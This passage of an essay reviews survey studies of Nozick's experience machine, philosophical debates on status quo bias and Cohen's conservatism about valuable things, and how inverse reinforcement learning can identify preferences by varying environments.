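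In 2011, a group of 124 students read nearly the same story about Boris, and 60 percent chose the machine. In their version, people on the machine still made autonomous decisions, whereas in the 2012 version they only felt as if they did. If Nozick is right that people want to do things themselves, the new wording should have made the machine less attractive. Support dropped by about 6 points, but a difference that small between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

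### Refusals that ignore part of the story

When Weijers asked the students to explain their choices, 34 percent of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that conflicted with the story, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. These students were refusing a worse machine than the one on offer, so their reasons are little evidence of how much they value reality.

The 34 percent amounts to about 22 of the 66 students in Weijers's sample who refused. If we discard those 22 answers, 44 of the remaining 57 students, or 77 percent, still choose reality. If we assume instead that all 22 would have entered a machine they fully believed in, 44 of 79 choose reality, or 56 percent. Nozick's majority remains in both cases, but it is small in the second.

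Another 10 percent of the refusals came from students who, in Weijers's view, had exaggerated something in the story, such as by calling the machine scary or unnatural. If those students would have entered as well, the share choosing reality falls to about 47 percent. But the Encyclopedia objects that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it, and this seems right. A student who called the machine unnatural may have been briefly stating that reason.

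Written reasons are also an imperfect guide to what moved people. Weijers accepts that a student's real reason may have been unconscious. A student might choose reality because she loves her actual life, but write that machines break down because that is easier to explain. Excluding her answer would remove a real case of valuing reality.

Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found little sign that philosophers follow the rules of a thought experiment better than lay people do. Some lay people refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Löhr gave philosophers several versions of the story and found them only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of philosophers and 39 percent of lay people gave reasons that ignored or embellished the story.

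Refusing for oneself and accepting for a stranger isn't always a mistake, though. A woman with a happy marriage knows what she would be giving up, but she doesn't know what Boris would be. She might sensibly think that he has less to lose, unless the story rules this out and she has fully understood that it does.

A much larger survey also suggests that training makes little difference. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from 2020, 13 percent of 1,642 philosophers said they would enter the experience machine, 77 percent said they would not, and the rest gave some other answer. Among those who said yes or no, 85 percent refused, almost exactly the same share as among Weijers's students. But the survey didn't describe the machine. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers explain that they left readers to fill in the details, and suggest that perhaps they should have asked whether it is rational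 to enter. Some of those who refused may have assumed that the machine would take them away from their children, while others assumed that it would not.

### Two equally happy lives

In Weijers's story, Boris can choose a more real life or a much more pleasant one. Rowland rewrote the story to find out what people would choose for Boris if both lives were equally pleasant. Boris has still spent half his life on the machine, but now half of his most enjoyable experiences happened there and half in reality. He knows that his future will be equally long and happy either way. The machine will not break. He cannot carry on as before, because he will die unless he chooses one of the two lives.

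Rowland gave this story to 81 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 73 of them (90 percent) said Boris should choose the real life. Of the 8 who chose the machine, 7 had ticked the wrong box or thought, contrary to the story, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. So disbelieving the story can also lead people to choose the machine.

The Internet Encyclopedia considers the lack of an "equally good" box a mistake large enough to severely undermine the study. Rowland gives three reasons for thinking that very few people would have used a third box:

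1. Only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference.
2. Most of them wrote that reality matters in itself.
3. People who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and hardly anyone ticked the machine.

The third reason is weak because the freebie problem would lead hedonists with slight doubts to favor reality instead of splitting evenly. The second reason is better, because someone who was only playing it safe probably wouldn't explain her choice by saying that reality matters in itself. So the Encyclopedia's verdict seems too harsh. The survey is decent evidence that most people value reality at least somewhat for its own sake, but it can't show how much, because nobody had to give up anything to get it.

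### Keeping the same friends

Smith proposes that people cling to their present lives, whether real or simulated, because they don't want to lose particular people and places. He tested this in 2011 with two versions of De Brigard's story. In one, returning to reality means building new relationships and getting used to an unfamiliar place. In the other, somebody has recreated everyone and everything from the simulation in reality, so life continues just as before. According to Weijers, Smith thinks people have a rational preference for holding on to things of value, rather than a bias.

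Weijers agrees that this could account for his own results as well as De Brigard's. A person choosing for a stranger would not lose her own friends, so she finds it easier to recommend the machine. He accepts that in De Brigard's survey, losing relationships may have made status quo bias look larger than it was, though he thinks some bias would remain. He also points out that Smith's second version, like Rowland's, lets people choose reality without giving anything up.

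Weijers ran two surveys to test the importance of relationships and presented them in 2018. In both, the reader imagines that it is 2062 and she has to decide whether to accept a permanent place on an experience machine. She has tried one and found it vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life, with none of the usual health problems. Each machine serves one person, so she would never meet anyone real on it, but she would meet enhanced versions of her favorite people. She has to judge what would be best for her, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

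Of 140 American online workers who read this story, 42 percent said that they should accept. In a second version, Weijers added that all of the reader's family, friends and dependents had already gone onto their own machines, where the reader could never contact them. Of the 101 people who read that version, 68 percent said that they should accept. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

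Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. But the surveys counted how many people chose reality, and that number can change a lot when people's values change only a little. Suppose everyone rates the machine at 10 and staying in reality at 11, and losing their friends lowers the second rating to 9. Support for reality would fall from 100 percent to zero, although the value of staying fell by less than a fifth.

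It is also unclear what people were trying to keep. The second survey took away two things at once:

| Choice | Real contact with her friends | The experience of being with them | Extra pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out, and friends stay too | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stays out after friends have left | No | No | No |
| Enters, in either survey | No | Yes | Yes |

Once her friends have gone, a woman has less reason to stay in reality whether she loves the friends themselves or cares only about the experience of being with them, which she can now get only from the machine. Weijers suggests that people don't want to lose their *experience* of continuing relationships, but his results fit either explanation. A third survey could test which is right by filling reality with robots that looked and acted just like the missing friends, like the robot spouses Hewitt Rawlette discussed. If people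 then went back to choosing reality, they had probably missed the experience. If they still chose the machine, they had probably stayed in the first story for their real friends.

When everyone a person trusts has chosen the machine, she has some evidence that it is a good choice. So the new version may have made the machine more attractive as well as making reality lonelier.

Weijers also looked for personal traits that predicted people's answers. In the first survey, those who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept the machine, as were those interested in virtual reality. Depressed people may want the machine's pleasure more because they have less of their own. People with supportive and rewarding relationships were more likely to accept in both surveys. A wish to get their friends back could explain this in the second survey, but not in the first, where they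 hadn't lost their friends. Weijers tested many traits without correcting for their number and labeled the exercise "fishing," so these patterns are at most ideas for further study.

Weijers has only proposed thought experiments about places. In one, a person has to enter a machine and can bring copies of either all the people she likes or all the places she likes. In another, every other human is gone, and she can either stay in her familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates her relationships. Weijers expects her to choose the people each time, and asks his audience, "Relationships right?" He is very likely correct, but he supplied the answer himself, much as Nozick did with "surely".

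### Trading reality for pleasure

Suppose that a person values both pleasure and contact with reality for their own sakes. Let R be the weight she gives to reality, and P the weight she gives to the extra pleasure on the machine. If the story has removed every other reason for choosing, she should choose reality when R is greater than P, and the machine when P is greater than R. Here is how three people would answer:

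| Weight given to reality | No extra pleasure (P = 0) | A lot of extra pleasure (P = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | Indifferent | Machine |
| R = 4 | Reality | Machine |
| R = 15 | Reality | Reality |

Someone who asks only about the very pleasant machine can't tell the first person from the second, because both accept it, although one is a hedonist and the other gives reality some final value. So a majority for the machine wouldn't show that reality has no final value for most people. A refusal shows that R is greater than P, but nobody knows how much "vastly more enjoyable" is worth to the person answering.

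In Rowland's survey, which resembles the middle column, 90 percent chose reality. About 45 percent did in response to Weijers's story about Boris, which resembles the last column. Both results fit Rowland's suggestion that many people value both reality and pleasure but give pleasure more weight. Taken at face value, they suggest that around 45 percent of people are like the woman in the last row, another 45 percent are like the one in the middle row, and 10 percent or fewer care nothing for reality. These figures are rough because different kinds of people took the two surveys, and some of Rowland's respondents may have chosen reality only to break a tie.

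Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, reaches a similar conclusion about experience machine stories in general. He argues that people's answers are calculations about what they would gain and lose, not direct intuitions about what is valuable. This would help explain why the answers vary so much between stories. If he is right, a change in the answers needn't mean that either set was biased, since people may gain more or lose less in the later story.

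The main results are easier to compare side by side:

| Story | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Equally happy lives for a stranger (Rowland) | 81 online workers | 10% |
| Nozick's original (Weijers) | 79 students | 16% |
| A more pleasant life for oneself (Weijers) | 140 online workers | 42% |
| A more pleasant life for a stranger who is half used to it (Weijers) | 77 students | 55% |
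| A more pleasant life for oneself, after friends have left (Weijers) | 101 online workers | 68% |

The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the experience machine with an "experience pill", which makes a person feel much better without changing what she perceives, so she still lives in the real world among real people. In their 2018 study, as described by the Internet Encyclopedia, 29 percent of people would use the machine and 53 percent would take the pill. If people trade off pleasure against reality, we would expect more of them to choose the pill, since they give up less by taking it. But pills are also more familiar than tanks and electrodes, and this alone may have persuaded some people.

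Taking the pill would not have cut people off from reality, so the 47 percent who refused it must have had some other objection. The Encyclopedia suggests that the pill makes people choose between pleasure and having feelings that suit their situation. A man who took it might feel cheerful at his mother's funeral. Some people who refuse the machine probably have this objection too, so we shouldn't attribute every refusal to a desire for contact with reality.

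We also shouldn't count everyone who accepts Nozick's machine as a hedonist, because it offers adventure, variety and the feeling of having achieved something, as well as pleasure. In 2021, Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a machine that provides only a constant high, rather like heroin, with no virtual world. She described a future in which every sentient being is connected to one and asked whether we should desire it. Only 5.3 percent said yes. According to the Encyclopedia, asking about everyone may have prompted moral judgments, and some people may have pictured the high as boring or disgusting. But the result raises the possibility that many people who accept Nozick's machine want a rich life and are willing to have a simulated one.

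In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) examined how ordinary people apply terms such as "happy", "doing well" and "good life". They found that the use of all these terms depended far more on a person's psychological state than on external conditions. This is compatible with Rowland's 90 percent, because a person can think that external conditions matter much less than feelings and still use those conditions to choose between two lives that feel equally good.

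### Students, online workers and imaginary choices

The table also shows how comparing surveys can mislead. Weijers describes his 2062 story as "basically a clean version of Nozick's original", yet 42 percent of online workers accepted that machine, while 16 percent of his students accepted Nozick's. This gap is as large as the one he attributes to losing every friend and relative. The cleaner wording probably explains part of it, since his first step added 16 points among students. The rest may come from differences between students and online workers, or from asking what would be best instead of what people would do. None of these surveys had a large or varied enough sample to show what people in general would choose.

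Most of the surveys also forced people to choose. Stevenson is troubled that participants couldn't say that they didn't know, how difficult the choice was, or how certain they were. A student who leaned slightly toward reality counts the same as one who would never give it up.

Smith objects more generally that nobody answering a questionnaire can adopt the state of mind of a person who really faces such a choice. The Encyclopedia replies that this may be an advantage, because people who aren't under pressure can think more rationally about what is good. That is a fair answer for a philosopher evaluating hedonism, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a particular woman would miss her real life, since her fear or grief at the moment of choosing might be the best evidence of what she cares about.

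No one can offer people a working experience machine, but researchers can test whether people would give up money for smaller things that are real rather than only seem so. The AEA RCT Registry (2023), where economists register experiments, lists one such plan. A participant called Alex will receive two books by the economists Paul Milgrom and Al Roth, with either handwritten notes from them to Alex or fake notes that nobody can tell from the originals. Alex prefers the originals. Other participants decide how much of a surprise cash bonus Alex should lose to get them, by choosing between the original notes and the fake notes plus a sum that rises in steps from $1 to $50.

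They make this decision once for a case in which Alex will know which books he has, and once for a case in which he won't. If they would give up $10 of his bonus even when he will never know, they must think real notes are worth at least that much to him, apart from any effect on how he feels. The amount at which they switch to the fakes is a rough price for authenticity, which none of the experience machine surveys can provide. However, the money is Alex's, not theirs, and they may just be respecting a preference they know he has. The researchers also planned to ask the same participants whether they would enter Nozick's machine, to see whether people who pay for real notes are the ones who refuse it.

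## Whether reluctance to replace what exists is an error

A tester who wants to know how much Alice values her grandmother's ring can see how reluctant she is to exchange it. Part of her reluctance may be there only because she already has the ring. Someone persuaded by the experiments on status quo bias will subtract that part as an error. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought people are often right to favor valuable things that already exist. If he is right, subtracting that part may remove some of what the tester was trying to measure.

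### Cohen's case for keeping valuable things

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, describes and begins to defend a bias toward keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen was a Marxist, and he endorsed conservatism without abandoning socialism (Harry, 2007, *The Truth in Conservatism*). In one of his examples, someone happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to make a slightly better one. Cohen says that this person mistreats the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". She cared about the beauty and saw the statue only as the thing that happened to hold it.

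Cohen thinks there are two ways to value a thing for more than the value it holds. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates both. Michelangelo's *David* has *particular value*, which belongs to it as the particular valuable thing it is, whoever is looking at it. A wedding dress has *personal value* for the woman who wore it because of its relation to her, and she has reason to keep it even if she could have a more beautiful one. Suppose a family could have a livelier, friendlier puppy if they put down their arthritic old dog, Jessie. Pugh and his co-authors think that replacing Jessie would fail to honor her personal value, and perhaps her particular value as well.

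A large enough improvement can justify a replacement despite the bias, though Cohen thinks people should still regret what they lose. He declined to say how large the improvement has to be. Bader, in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, adds an extra value, Δ, to the ordinary value of an existing thing, so a replacement must be better by more than Δ. If a statue is worth 100 and Δ is 5, the owner should refuse a replacement worth 103 and accept one worth 107.

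Bader points out that the replacement will have its own Δ as soon as it exists. Suppose the owner mistakenly takes the statue worth 103. She should now refuse the one worth 107, because it is only 4 better than what she has, although she should have chosen it in the first place. Looking back, she should also be glad of the exchange she should have refused, because 103 + 5 is more than 100 + 5. Bader concludes that Cohen should say existing things have a status people must respect, instead of treating their importance as extra value. Testers could also mistake this owner for someone with status quo bias, because she would cling to each statue in turn even though she follows Cohen's principle consistently.

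### Whether preferring the present option is irrational

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that such a preference is sometimes fully rational. He uses "status quo bias" for any tendency to prefer an option because it is the present one, and leaves open whether the tendency is a mistake. His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of theory. On a *subjective* theory, nobody's basic preferences are irrational because of what they are for, though they may be uninformed or arbitrary. On an *objective* theory, the things people prefer can themselves give them reasons, so preferring agony to a mild itch is irrational however consistently someone does it. The argument then runs:

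1. A subjective theory can count the pull of the present option as irrational only if better information and clearer thinking would remove it, or if it is arbitrary.
2. In many cases, there is no good evidence that better information would remove it.
3. It is not arbitrary in any sense that a subjective theory can use.
4. So people who hold a subjective theory have no good grounds for condemning it.
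5. On an objective theory, Cohen's principle may be true, and it would give people a reason to prefer some existing things.
6. So on a plausible objective theory, the preference is sometimes fully rational.

In support of step 2, Nebel notes that economists have found this reluctance even where people seem to know as much about the alternative as about what they have. A subjectivist would be assuming the answer if they simply declared that ideally rational people would ignore which option is the present one. That would be like calling a man's love of coffee irrational because his ideal self is defined as someone who doesn't drink it.

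Step 3 is less obvious. When the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked people to choose the color of a new car, people tended to prefer whichever color the researchers had arbitrarily made the status quo. This preference looks as arbitrary as any, so Nebel asks what would make it arbitrary. He considers Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man's attitude might be arbitrary because "on a Tuesday" is an artificial category, but a woman whose greatest aim is to count negatively charged particles cares about a natural category, and her aim seems arbitrary too. "The option I have now" is also no more artificial than "what is good for me", which people can rationally care about.

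Nebel thinks these attitudes are arbitrary because nothing about Tuesdays or particles gives anyone a reason to have them. Subjectivists can't say this, because they don't believe in reasons of that kind. They also can't show that an attachment to a practice is arbitrary by pointing out that the practice began by chance. Suppose a country chose to drive on the left by tossing a coin, and a genie offers to switch everyone to the right without expense or disruption. Many people would see no reason to stay on the left, but the coin toss can't explain why, since something with an accidental origin may still be worth keeping.

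For step 5, Nebel recalls the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later receives ten more. Even if the new children are just as good, Job has reason to wish he had kept his original family. Cohen's principle extends this attitude to valuable things in general. It could also give opponents of human enhancement a partial answer to Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, because a change in either direction might destroy something worth keeping.

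Nebel doesn't offer a new defense of Cohen's principle, and he warns that people may use it to rationalize preferring the status quo too often, especially where the status quo is unjust. The first half of his argument is more useful to a tester, who is trying to find out what Alice cares about and so has to take Alice's basic preferences more or less as they are. If Nebel is right, the tester can't dismiss one of those preferences as a bias just because it favors the present option.

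But Alice herself might dismiss it. Suppose she learns that a coin toss decided which color she started with, and that people tend to stick with whatever color they are given. If she then wants the other color, her first choice was a mistake by her own standards. Nebel points out that we often can't assume people would change their minds this way, but a tester can tell Alice the facts and ask her again.

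### Three reasons to preserve a thing

In Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, the question becomes *why* people should keep a valuable thing when something as good or better could replace it. There are three answers:

| Kind of conservatism | Reason to keep the thing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Existential (Cohen) | It exists and is valuable for its own sake | It applies to too much, including passing pleasures |
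| Attitudinal (Samuel Scheffler) | We value it, and it is worth valuing | It leaves out things that nobody values |
| Object-affecting (Nebel) | Being preserved is good for the thing itself | It is unclear which things can be better or worse off |

Nebel agrees with Cohen that people should care about valuable things and not just about the value in them, but he denies that this is enough to rule out replacing them. Suppose a collector loses one of Princess Diana's dresses in acquiring another that she values in the same way and to the same degree. She may have no more to regret than someone who swaps one ten-dollar bill for another, even though she never regarded either dress as a mere means.

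Existential conservatism also seems to recommend keeping the wrong things. Nobody has reason to preserve a chalk drawing on a sidewalk forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. Suppose All Souls, Cohen's old-fashioned Oxford college, became a Christian rock record label. If the label had any value of its own, Cohen's principle would give people a reason to preserve it and no reason to bring back the college.

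Scheffler's view avoids these problems by starting from people's attachments. The fellows of All Souls would still be attached to the old college and wouldn't yet care about the label. People don't usually get attached to individual sensations. But Nebel thinks Scheffler's view leaves too much out. He doesn't value opera, for example, yet he thinks he has some reason not to let it disappear. He thinks the same about great works of art that nobody appreciates, and about distant planets that nobody knows well enough to be attached to.

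Nebel himself proposes that some things are worth caring about for their own sakes, so we should want things to go well for *them*. People are the clearest case, but he is inclined to include artworks, friendships and ecosystems. Destroying a sculpture is bad for the sculpture, while failing to create a new one leaves no sculpture worse off, so people have a reason to keep the old sculpture that they don't have for making the new one. Pleasure is different because people care about it for the sake of whoever feels it, so they have no such reason to keep one pleasure when they could replace it with a better one.

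The weak point in Nebel's view is the idea that a sculpture has interests. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, adds that the view does not easily handle cases where a lost thing is returned, because its replacement already exists and may be just as worth caring about. Quigley prefers a broader version of Scheffler's view, on which people grow attached to things by living with them, whether or not the things have much value, as Cohen did to a favorite pencil eraser. This attachment builds up with familiarity and fades slowly after a loss. Quigley also doubts that ordinary people have strong views about preserving the distant planets.

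Quigley's account is the most useful of these to a tester because it describes something observable in the person. Quigley says that breaking an attachment is painful, and that this is a reason to favor the thing someone is attached to. The tester then has to settle whether the pain is Alice's *only* reason for keeping her ring. If it is, she is keeping the ring as a means of avoiding pain. The tester could check this by offering her the copy along with a pill that prevents any grief.

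### Other explanations of Cohen's examples

Many of Cohen's examples are old things with distinguished pasts, and Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, shows that their history may explain much of the reluctance to replace them. Suppose All Souls could modernize its traditions to match those of other research universities. The existing traditions may be valuable for their own sake because of their history, and they may also keep up morale. If so, the college could lose more than it gained by changing them. Somebody who always wants the most valuable outcome could agree with Cohen about All Souls without accepting any special reason to preserve what exists.

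Pugh and colleagues test this explanation with a story about Michelangelo. In the first version, he can make a sculpture of Eve that is better than *David*, but only by destroying *David* for its rare material. Most people would presumably tell him not to. In the second version, he has just finished *Eve* and realizes that he could turn it into something better still. Destroying *Eve* seems much more acceptable, although it also exists and is more beautiful than *David*. The difference is that people haven't admired *Eve* for centuries. So the appeal of Cohen's principle may come largely from extrinsic final value of the kind that heirlooms have.

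Sass thinks that history doesn't explain everything, because people seem to have stronger reasons to preserve some things than to create them. He imagines a town that has to choose between a cathedral and a theme park. His argument uses a pattern of numbers for the strength of each reason, which fits this choice as follows:

| | Strength of the reason to create it | Strength of the reason to preserve it |
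|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | 90 | 98 |
| Theme park | 95 | 95 |

If the cathedral already stands, the town should keep it rather than replace it with the theme park, since 98 is more than 95. If the town has neither, it should build the theme park, even if a new cathedral would have acquired the same kind of history by the time the park opened. Sass suggests that tearing down the old cathedral would disrespect the town's heritage, but that not building a new one would not disrespect anything.

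The objection that these numbers merely describe status quo bias seems to fail, because the bias should also raise the second number for the theme park, which Sass leaves at 95. He thinks that people have no such loyalty to things they value only for their usefulness. It would seem strange, for example, if an executive grieved for her old office after moving to a slightly better one. Experiments are needed to determine whether people are this selective.

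O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) also argues that Cohen's own examples don't favor his principle over standard theories of value, but it offers another example that might. In Quigley's summary, the example compares two possible histories of the world. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed until it is destroyed at a certain moment. In the second, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. The thing exists for equally long in both, but only the first history contains a loss. People who prefer the second history have some reason to accept Cohen's view.

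This case is especially helpful because neither history is the status quo, so a person can't prefer one out of attachment to what she has. O'Brien also adjusts the story so that the person choosing would live alongside the valuable thing all her life in either history. But the example is very abstract. Quigley doubts that a preference this faint could explain people's strong feelings about replacing things they love, and that seems right.

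Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu suspected that Cohen's intuition is simply status quo bias. Nebel agrees, but doesn't think this discredits Cohen. Cohen replied that Bostrom and Ord were concerned only with the value of consequences, while he was talking about how to treat valuable things. Nebel finds this unconvincing, because the world may be better when people treat valuable things properly. *Warrants to conserve (2021)* proposes avoiding the dispute by holding that certain features of a thing directly warrant conserving it, whether or not people are biased toward the status quo.

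The charge does weaken Cohen's argument. If people would feel reluctant to destroy the statue whether or not his principle was true, their reluctance is poor evidence for it. But a tester wants to know whether a person's reluctance applies to certain things or to anything the person happens to have, not whether the principle is true.

### Mugs and security blankets

If people are reluctant to give things up merely because they have them, they should be reluctant to give up even an object that someone handed them at random a minute ago. If they are reluctant because they value particular things, they should give up most objects readily and refuse to part with a few. Both explanations can be true of the same person, so the evidence can at best show how much each contributes.

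The students who received a mug or a chocolate bar at random provide the best evidence for the first. Only about 10 percent traded, so roughly 40 in every 100 must have kept a reward they would not have picked. They had owned it too briefly for it to acquire much of a history. Cohen's concern for particular things can't explain the result either, because trading an object doesn't destroy it.

Evidence for the second explanation comes from the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom, who offered children copies of their own toys. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* describes how they showed children a scientific-looking machine that could apparently copy any object. The machine was really a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in a replica. Among the children who had a special object that they took to bed every night, a quarter refused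 to let the machine copy it, and most of the others wanted the original back. In total, well over half of these children were unwilling to settle for a copy.

In Hood and Bloom's *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), children were more willing to take a perfect copy of a favorite toy than of an attachment object. The children already owned both kinds of object, so ownership alone can't explain the difference.

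In a second study, children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but they didn't prefer the original of another kind of valuable object. The children had never owned the Queen's things, so neither habit nor personal attachment can explain the preference. It looks like an early form of adults' attitude toward Diana's dress.

| Explanation | Mug received minutes ago | Favorite toy | Toy from bed | The Queen's possession |
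|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of the present option | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | No preference |
| Attachment through familiarity | Trades if the other is nicer | May keep it | Keeps it | No preference |
| Value based on history | Trades if the other is nicer | Accepts a copy | Keeps it | Prefers the original |
| What researchers found | About 90% kept what they had | More willing to accept a copy | Most wanted the original | Often valued the original more |

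No single explanation fits the whole bottom row. The pull of the present option explains the mugs, but the Queen's possession needs a different explanation. The toy from bed fits every explanation, so it helps distinguish between them only when compared with the favorite toy. The contrast between the two toys also fits Smith's suggestion that people who stay in a simulated life are holding on to particular people and places.

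However, some of the children may have doubted that the copy was complete. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed 5- and 6-year-olds a live hamster that a machine had apparently duplicated. The children thought that more of the hamster's physical properties than its memories had carried over. A child who half believes that her bear remembers her might refuse a duplicate because she thinks it wouldn't remember her. Like a child who accepted the copy, she would want a bear that knows her, but she would have different beliefs about what the machine copies.

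In an essay on why people prefer originals, Hood gives a related explanation, which psychologists call essentialism. People tend to believe that an object has some underlying property that makes it the thing it is. One working polystyrene cup will do as well as another, but an original seems to have something its copy lacks. Even if no such property exists, it may be part of what a child wants when she asks for her own blanket. A tester should find out whether she would stop preferring her own blanket if she learned that the property doesn't exist, though a five-year-old is unlikely to be able to answer that.

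It would also be wrong to dismiss the children's attachments because they began by accident. Few children choose their security blanket. Presumably, someone usually put it in the crib and it stayed there. In that respect the blanket is like a randomly assigned mug, except that the child has since slept with it for years. That is a reason to look at how a preference changes over time, since reluctance to give up a new possession appears at once, while attachment grows slowly and can outlast the object.

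### What a tester may subtract

A tester can estimate how much a person favors an object just because she already has it by using an object she has no other reason to keep. Suppose Alice would give up her grandmother's ring only for an exact copy plus $150. That morning the tester gave her a plain ring at random, and she wants $10 to exchange it for an identical one. If the preference for what she already has is worth a fixed amount, the tester can subtract that $10 from the $150, leaving $140 that this preference doesn't explain.

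The subtraction is different if Alice counts every loss double. The plain ring is then worth $10 to her. Giving it up feels like losing $20, and the identical one brings back only $10, so she asks for the other $10. If her grandmother's ring is also worth $10 as jewelry, and its history is worth h, then

2 × (10 + h) − 10 = 150

and h is $70. The tester should therefore report a range, from $70 to $140, unless she has some way to tell how Alice's loss aversion works. On both figures, most of what looks like status quo bias in the plain ring is beside the point for the other one.

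She may also subtract any reluctance that Alice gives up once she understands where it came from. If Alice is still attached to the ring after understanding this, her attachment should stay in the total, even if she would have grown just as attached to a different ring.

The remaining reluctance may be of two kinds, and the mug experiment suggests a way to separate them. The tester can make the same offer twice, saying first that a museum will look after the original ring and then that a jeweler will melt it down. If Alice accepts the first offer and refuses the second, she wants the ring to survive, as Cohen would, but doesn't need to own it. If she refuses both, she wants to keep it herself. An assistant that knew only that she had refused to have the ring melted down might guard it when she would have been happy to give it away.

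## What choices in changed environments can identify

Suppose we tell Alice first that a museum will keep her ring if she gives it up, and then that a jeweler will melt it down. The ring stays the same, but the consequences of giving it up change. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from behavior, can use such changes. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the basic version of the problem. An observer knows the environment, meaning the possible states, the available actions and where each action leads. The observer sees an agent behave optimally and tries to find the reward function that makes this behavior optimal.

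Many different reward functions can usually explain the same behavior. If every state had the same reward, any behavior would be optimal, so indifference can explain whatever an agent does. Amin and Singh give a less trivial example, in which an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square labeled x. The agent may like only x, or it may also like a square y, though less, and pass through y whenever this doesn't make the trip longer. Its paths are the same in both cases. When the observer moves some walls, the agent's new path reveals that it does like y. In another maze, it goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If a reward loses a fifth of its value with every step of delay, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, of x.

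### Reward functions that fit the same behavior

Some differences between reward functions never affect behavior. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a way to change rewards without changing which policies are best, now known as potential shaping. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential. Then, for every move from s to the next state s′, let

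new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Suppose that γ is 1, and that the climber's slope has a potential of 5 while the village and the summit have 0. Her rewards are then

original: slope −1, summit 20, total 19

shaped: slope −1 + 5 = 4, summit 20 − 5 = 15, total 19

In the shaped version, she seems to enjoy the slope because she gets the extra 5 when she arrives. She loses it when she leaves, so another day on the slope is still worth −1 + 5 − 5 = −1. An assistant that learned these rewards would keep her moving, unlike the one that confused means with ends and left her on the slope forever.

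Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a short proof. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the rewards preserves the best actions in every environment.

A shaped reward function leads to the same best behavior as the true one in every environment, so changing the environment cannot expose it by altering that behavior. For the same reason, an assistant that learned a shaped reward function would do no harm. A reward function is dangerous if it leads to the same best behavior as the true one only in the environment where the observer was watching.

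### A substitute as a new environment

Offering a substitute creates a new environment, because it adds a second way to reach the same end. Let M now be the state in which Alice eats vegetables, S the state in which she takes the capsule, and E the state in which she enjoys good health. The rewards of M, S and E are m, s and 10. Suppose for now that vegetables and the capsule are both certain to lead to good health.

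Before the capsule exists, Alice can eat vegetables, which earns her m + 10, or skip them, which earns 0. She eats them as long as m is above −10. An observer who watches her eat vegetables every day for years learns only that m is above −10.

Once the capsule exists, vegetables yield m + 10 and the capsule yields s + 10. The two 10s cancel, so she chooses vegetables whenever m is greater than s.

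| What Alice feels | m | s | Before the capsule | After the capsule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes vegetables, doesn't mind capsules | 4 | 0 | Vegetables | Vegetables |
| Doesn't mind vegetables, dislikes capsules | 0 | −4 | Vegetables | Vegetables |
| Dislikes both, capsules more | −3 | −7 | Vegetables | Vegetables |
| Doesn't mind either | 0 | 0 | Vegetables | Either |
| Dislikes vegetables, doesn't mind capsules | −3 | 0 | Vegetables | Capsule |

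The offer separates the last two rows from the others, but it can't distinguish disliking the capsule from valuing vegetables. Adding a bonus to the capsule doesn't help, because in each of the first three rows Alice would switch for any bonus worth more than 4.

An observer could tell these three rows apart by making vegetables unnecessary for Alice's health. Suppose an injection has already taken care of her health for the year, so she will reach E whatever she eats. She will keep eating vegetables if she likes them, stop if she dislikes them, and may do either if she is indifferent. But this only compares eating vegetables with skipping them. Adding 5 to every state's reward, including the reward for skipping, would not change her choices as long as all the options take equally long. So "Alice values vegetables for their own sake" has to mean that she gives them more reward than some neutral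 alternative, and someone has to decide what counts as neutral.

### How many environments are enough

Learning how Alice feels about one vegetable dish took three environments. Amin and Singh worked out how many environments an observer would need in general, assuming that the agent always behaves optimally, that its reward depends only on its state, and that the observer can build any environment.

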